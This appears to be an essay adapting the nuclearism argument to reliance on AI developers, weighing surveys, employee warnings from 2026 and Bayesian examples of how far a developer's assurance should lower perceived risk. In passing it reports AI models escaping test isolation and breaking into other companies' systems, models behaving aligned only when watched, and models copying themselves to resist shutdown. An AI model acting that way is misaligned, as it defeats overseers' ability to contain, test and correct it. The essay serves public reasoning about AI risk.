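Faith in an AI protector would do the most harm if it led people to underestimate the danger from AI itself. Lifton and Falk thought something like this had happened with the bomb. Their argument, adapted to AI, has five premises:

1. People face a danger that they can't control themselves.
2. They depend on a protector to deal with it.
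3. Depending on the protector makes them more confident in it than the evidence justifies.
4. That confidence lowers their estimate of the risk.
5. The protector is itself a source of the danger.

If all five premises are true, people will be too calm about the thing they rely on. But some of the premises are much better supported than others, and they don't all describe the same people.

Some sceptics reject the idea of an uncontrollable danger from AI. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to oppress and kill other people. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who says the recent incidents have generally been security incidents. In one, in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested got around the controls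 meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Dinaburg admits alignment looks much harder than his work, but thinks better security may be a more achievable first step.

The argument holds even if these sceptics are right, because it requires only that no ordinary person can control the danger alone. That is true both of a government that uses AI to watch its citizens and of a superintelligence that escapes. People can still act together through law, as they did to make flying safer.

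### Whether people could just switch AI off

Another common reply is that people can always turn AI off. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists this among the standard technical objections to worrying about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics, in which 35 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

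Experts who agreed also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. They wanted artificial general intelligence to arrive sooner. The survey defined this as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Experts familiar with safety research were less confident in the off switch. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

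As the argument predicts, confidence in control goes together with a lower estimate of risk, but this is only a correlation. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research may explain some of the scepticism, but people who already worry about AI, such as safety researchers, may also be more likely to read the research. Field's averages imply that about seven safety researchers answered this question and that none agreed. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent to a little over 20.

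In a small experiment, Field also gave each expert one of four texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and then repeated his questions. Opinions hardly changed, and he found no clear difference between the texts. If the experts were confident mainly out of ignorance, a warning should have reduced their confidence at least a little, although one short passage can't teach anyone a field. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people he invited took part, so even the 35 per cent may not be typical.

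Confidence in an off switch is also different from faith in a protector, since an expert can trust the switch without trusting any company. That confidence is mostly justified for today's models, because their operators can shut them down. But it is doubtful that this will always be possible, since a model would be much harder to turn off if it had copied itself to other computers, or if hospitals and banks could no longer work without it.

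### Dependence, distrust and the September 2026 statements

The public doesn't obviously look to AI developers for protection. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, observes that many people deeply distrust everyone in the industry, and the American surveys support her. But people can depend on a protector they distrust, as they do when their town's only hospital is a bad one. If a company has trained a dangerous model, everyone else relies on that company to notice and contain the danger.

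This reply preserves the claim that people depend on AI developers, but it weakens the rest of the argument. If people depend on the developers and still distrust them, dependence has not made them overconfident. The experiments on ignorance and dependence gave only weak evidence that it would.

The developers' employees depend on them for a salary and often a sense of purpose, so they should be overconfident if anyone is. But in September 2026 several publicly expressed alarm. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admitted more fear in private than in the press.

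Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts from other current and former employees. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his shares in the company for a 1 per cent higher chance that people survive.

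*Are We Cooked?* (Revkin, 2026) reprints a statement that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, made in a personal capacity. Marks said that developers keep building AI because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise abuse the technology or build it less safely. He said that more senior employees were generally more worried and that many staff desperately wanted to slow down. Revkin also reprints a letter in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately.

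Some prominent researchers outside these companies agreed. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

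These statements can't show how common the fear is. Worried employees had more reason to post than calm ones, and Marks gave no figures for his claim about seniority. The letter was a request for the option of slowing down and did not mention extinction. Some employees may also have been worried before they joined. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from a team that had investigated the dangers of AI to a job helping design Claude's character. If AI companies attract people like him, their employees' alarm may not come from anything they have seen inside.

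Companies could also profit from the alarm. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, points out that a frightened government might impose rules that established AI companies can afford but new competitors can't. This is a good reason to examine the companies' proposals, but it doesn't explain Hubinger's views very well. He had already described himself as very worried about future models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written as evhub (2025). That essay was adapted from one he wrote for his colleagues at Anthropic, and a company gains little by advertising to its own staff.

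If these employees mean what they say, people can fear AI and rely on an AI company at the same time. The Livermore weapons designers were sure that nobody would use their bombs, but these researchers keep working on a product they think might kill everyone. They also described their fears to millions of readers, whereas doubling, which Lifton might have diagnosed, is supposed to create a second self that shields a person from such feelings. Marks's reasons, money and competition, are much closer to Falk's explanation. The question in these cases is why people accept a risk that they judge to be high.

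Faith could still distort their judgement by making them underestimate the risk from their own company in particular. A researcher might put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent if her company leads and 30 per cent if a rival does, which gives her a strong reason to stay. If the true figures are 28 and 30 per cent, she has hardly any reason to, although she was never complacent about AI in general. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) says that people at these companies are sure the technology is safer in their hands than in their competitors'. At most one company can be the safest, so if employees of several think it is theirs, most of them are wrong. Yampolskiy noted years earlier that AI researchers' careers, reputations and stock options make it hard for them to judge their own products impartially.

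### What a developer's assurance is worth

Trusting a protector that deserves it should lower someone's estimate of the risk, as with the inspector at the chemical plant. Reani and colleagues found that people who had more trust in the competence of the study's financial adviser tended to see less risk in its advice, but they found no such link for warm feelings towards it. They measured trust without manipulating it, so they can't show that it caused the lower estimates. One can calculate how far a developer's assurance should lower the estimate.

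Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new AI system is unsafe. The developer then announces that the system is safe. She believes it would say this 95 per cent of the time if the system were safe and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her new estimate should be

P(unsafe | assurance) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.94 ≈ 19%

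The announcement gives her almost no evidence, because she would probably have heard it whether or not the system was safe. But suppose she trusts the developer so much that she thinks it ten times as likely to vouch for a safe system as for an unsafe one. The odds that the system is unsafe then fall from 1:4 to 1:40, and her estimate drops to about 2.4 per cent. She now underestimates the danger by a factor of about eight, although her arithmetic is correct and possibly nobody has lied to her.

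| What the observer learns | How often, if the system is safe | How often, if it is unsafe | Her new estimate that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer says it is safe | 95% | 90% | 19% |
| The developer doesn't say it is safe | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| The developer says it is safe, and she treats this as ten-to-one evidence | 95% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| It passes an outside test that catches most unsafe systems | 95% | 20% | 5% |

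The developer would deserve that much trust only if it withheld its assurance from about nine in ten unsafe systems. Some companies may do better than the one in the example, particularly if they have delayed models when doing so hurt them. Anyone who knows of such a record should use different figures.

A developer's assurance can be weak evidence even if the developer is honest. If its tests miss most unsafe systems, it will call most of those systems safe even after running every test it knows. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers can no longer test how they behave when they think nobody is watching, and predicts that they "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes concerns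 that OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misbehaviour.

Repetition can make an assurance seem stronger than it is. Ten announcements from one company about the same tests provide little more evidence than one, but if the observer counted them as ten separate pieces of evidence, her estimate would fall from 20 to about 13 per cent.

### A protector that is also the danger

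Many useful protectors are dangerous. Some patients die from surgery, but most people are better off with surgeons than without them. AI could likewise be worth relying on if it removed more risk than it added.

However, a government that overrates such a protector may both overestimate the risk it removes and underestimate the risk it adds. Suppose a government thinks an AI defence system will cut the yearly risk of a catastrophic cyberattack from 5 to 1 per cent and add a 1 per cent risk of its own, for a total of about 2 per cent. If the system really cuts the first risk only to 3 per cent and adds another 3, the total rises to about 6 per cent and the country is worse off than before. Someone who overrates a door lock makes only the first mistake, because a lock adds no risk of burglary.

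The claim that the protector is itself a danger fits AI better than it fitted the bomb, because a country's own AI might act against its wishes, whereas American warheads could not decide to attack Americans. This is true even if the AI a country relies on and the AI it fears are different systems, as American and Soviet warheads were.

The parallel with nuclearism fits some plans for making AI safe especially well. Marks wrote that developers' plan, insofar as they have one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. People would then rely on one AI to protect them from another that might share its flaws.

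### How AI differs from the bomb

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of people's arguments about AI risk, includes the view that AI is frightening, especially in military hands, but that the nuclear analogy is invalid. At least four differences between AI and nuclear weapons affect the argument about faith.

Nuclear deterrence works only as long as nobody uses the weapons, so eighty-one years without an attack can't settle how safe it is. People use AI every day, so they can see some of its failures. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. Companies can change their minds in response to such failures. According to Hall, Anthropic at first described three break-ins by its models during tests more as operational failures than as alignment failures.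 After it found a fourth, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

Most of this evidence is about ordinary tasks, though. If a model completes a million of them without a serious failure, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious failure is below three in a million. At a billion tasks a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 serious failures. And no number of ordinary tasks can show what a model would do if given a real chance to seize control. In 2025 Hubinger thought most current models were pretty well aligned, but he did not assume that future ones would be.

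AI can also protect people in ways that don't require faith. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, published in 2025, breast screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than standard screening, with a similar rate of false alarms. But such benefits could make people underestimate unrelated dangers from AI, as reading about a technology's benefits did in the experiments on liking and risk. This bias could be stronger for AI than for the bomb, because people can see what AI does for them much more easily than what deterrence does.

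Governments built the bomb, whereas companies build most advanced AI. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why anyone would give "ruthless private companies" such power over the future. Their executives are unelected and have a commercial reason to reassure customers. But customers can leave, courts can demand documents, and employees can speak more freely than people in a weapons programme. Hubinger and Marks warned the public under their own names while working for Anthropic. By contrast, when the technician Mordechai Vanunu revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent eighteen years in prison. Falk's account of how official secrecy keeps the public dependent therefore applies less well to AI, at least until governments take over more of the work.

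The remaining difference is the alarm among AI developers' staff. Some nuclear scientists also campaigned against the weapons they had helped to build, but it is hard to think of a weapons laboratory whose head of safety publicly said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that its work would contribute to human extinction within a decade. Outsiders who remain calm about AI can't have been reassured by people like Hubinger.

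### Whether fear of AI is a religion

Some critics reverse Lifton's charge and say that the fear of AI is religious. Yampolskiy found people dismissing it as "crypto-religious" years before the current models. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Gilman that it seemed silly to expect AI either to make people immortal or to kill them all, with nothing in between. Gilman compares both expectations to political movements that, according to the philosopher Eric Voegelin, were trying to bring about the end of history by worldly means. In *We Want AI to Kill Us All*, Rensin (2026) says that AI probably won't kill everyone but that people long for it to because they want a higher judge to punish them.

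Under the narrower definition of religious faith, this fear is religious only if it survives contrary evidence and the people who hold it treat doubt as disloyal. Hubinger is a poor example, since he accepted good news about current models and gave a probability well short of certainty. A better example would be someone who treats every misbehaving model as proof of danger and every well-behaved one as proof of deception. The OpenAI researcher's prediction that models will seem aligned when they are not could encourage this habit. If the prediction is right, though, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence either way, and it certainly shouldn't raise a person's estimate of the danger.

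The fear could still be justified even if the critics are right about where it comes from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Other chemists accepted the ring because it explained their results.

The origin of a belief affects how much weight other people should give it. If fear of AI came entirely from a wish for judgement, people would feel it whether or not AI was dangerous, so their fear would be no evidence of danger. In the observer's calculation, the two probabilities would be equal, and her estimate would stay at 20 per cent rather than fall to zero. She would have to judge the danger from the break-ins, the tests and the arguments instead.

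The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists have shown remarkably little interest in where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. He thinks the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. It is fair to ask where the claims came from, because people who choose a career in AI safety are likely to issue warnings. If a safety researcher would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time about an unsafe system and 80 per cent of the time about a safe one, an observer who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the system was unsafe should raise that estimate only to 22 per cent after a warning. But Ball also says that the real counter-argument is about framing, not numbers or probabilities. That argument can't show that Coxon was wrong, though framing can explain why people listened to him.

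Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) uses religious language, but its argument is that earlier predictions of doom failed. It cites, among other examples, the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast of mass starvation. Failed forecasts are a good reason to doubt the people who made them, but a much weaker reason to doubt other people's forecasts about a different subject. Predictions of human extinction are also bound to have a bad track record, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

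### Signs of reasoned reliance

Neither calm nor fear shows whether someone is reasoning well about AI. It is more useful to look at how she treats evidence. A person whose reliance on an AI system or its developer is reasoned will usually do several of these things:

- **Name the evidence in advance.** She can say what would reduce her trust before it happens, and she reduces it when it does.
- **Apply the same standard to rivals.** She gives an assurance from a company she likes no more weight than the same assurance from an equally reliable company she dislikes.
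- **Distinguish "safer" from "safe".** Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.
- **Look for evidence the developer doesn't control.** Outside testers with full access to a model can tell her more than another announcement.
- **Judge benefits and risks separately.** She doesn't think a model is less likely to escape human control because it helped her doctor.

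The first sign is probably the most useful, because people are good at explaining away bad news after they hear it. The observer at 19 per cent could write down that she would raise her estimate to 35 per cent if the company hid a break-in, and lower it to 10 per cent if independent testers looked hard for dangerous behaviour and found none. Her figures may be poor guesses, but having written them down, she will find it harder to pretend later that a hidden break-in doesn't matter.

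Developers can make similar commitments, provided outsiders can check them. A company that promises to stop if its model becomes "too dangerous" can decide for itself what that means. It would be much harder to evade a promise to delay release if outside testers get the model to copy itself to another computer even once in a hundred attempts. People who fear AI should be just as specific about what would change their minds. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90 per cent should be able to say what would lower that estimate to 50.
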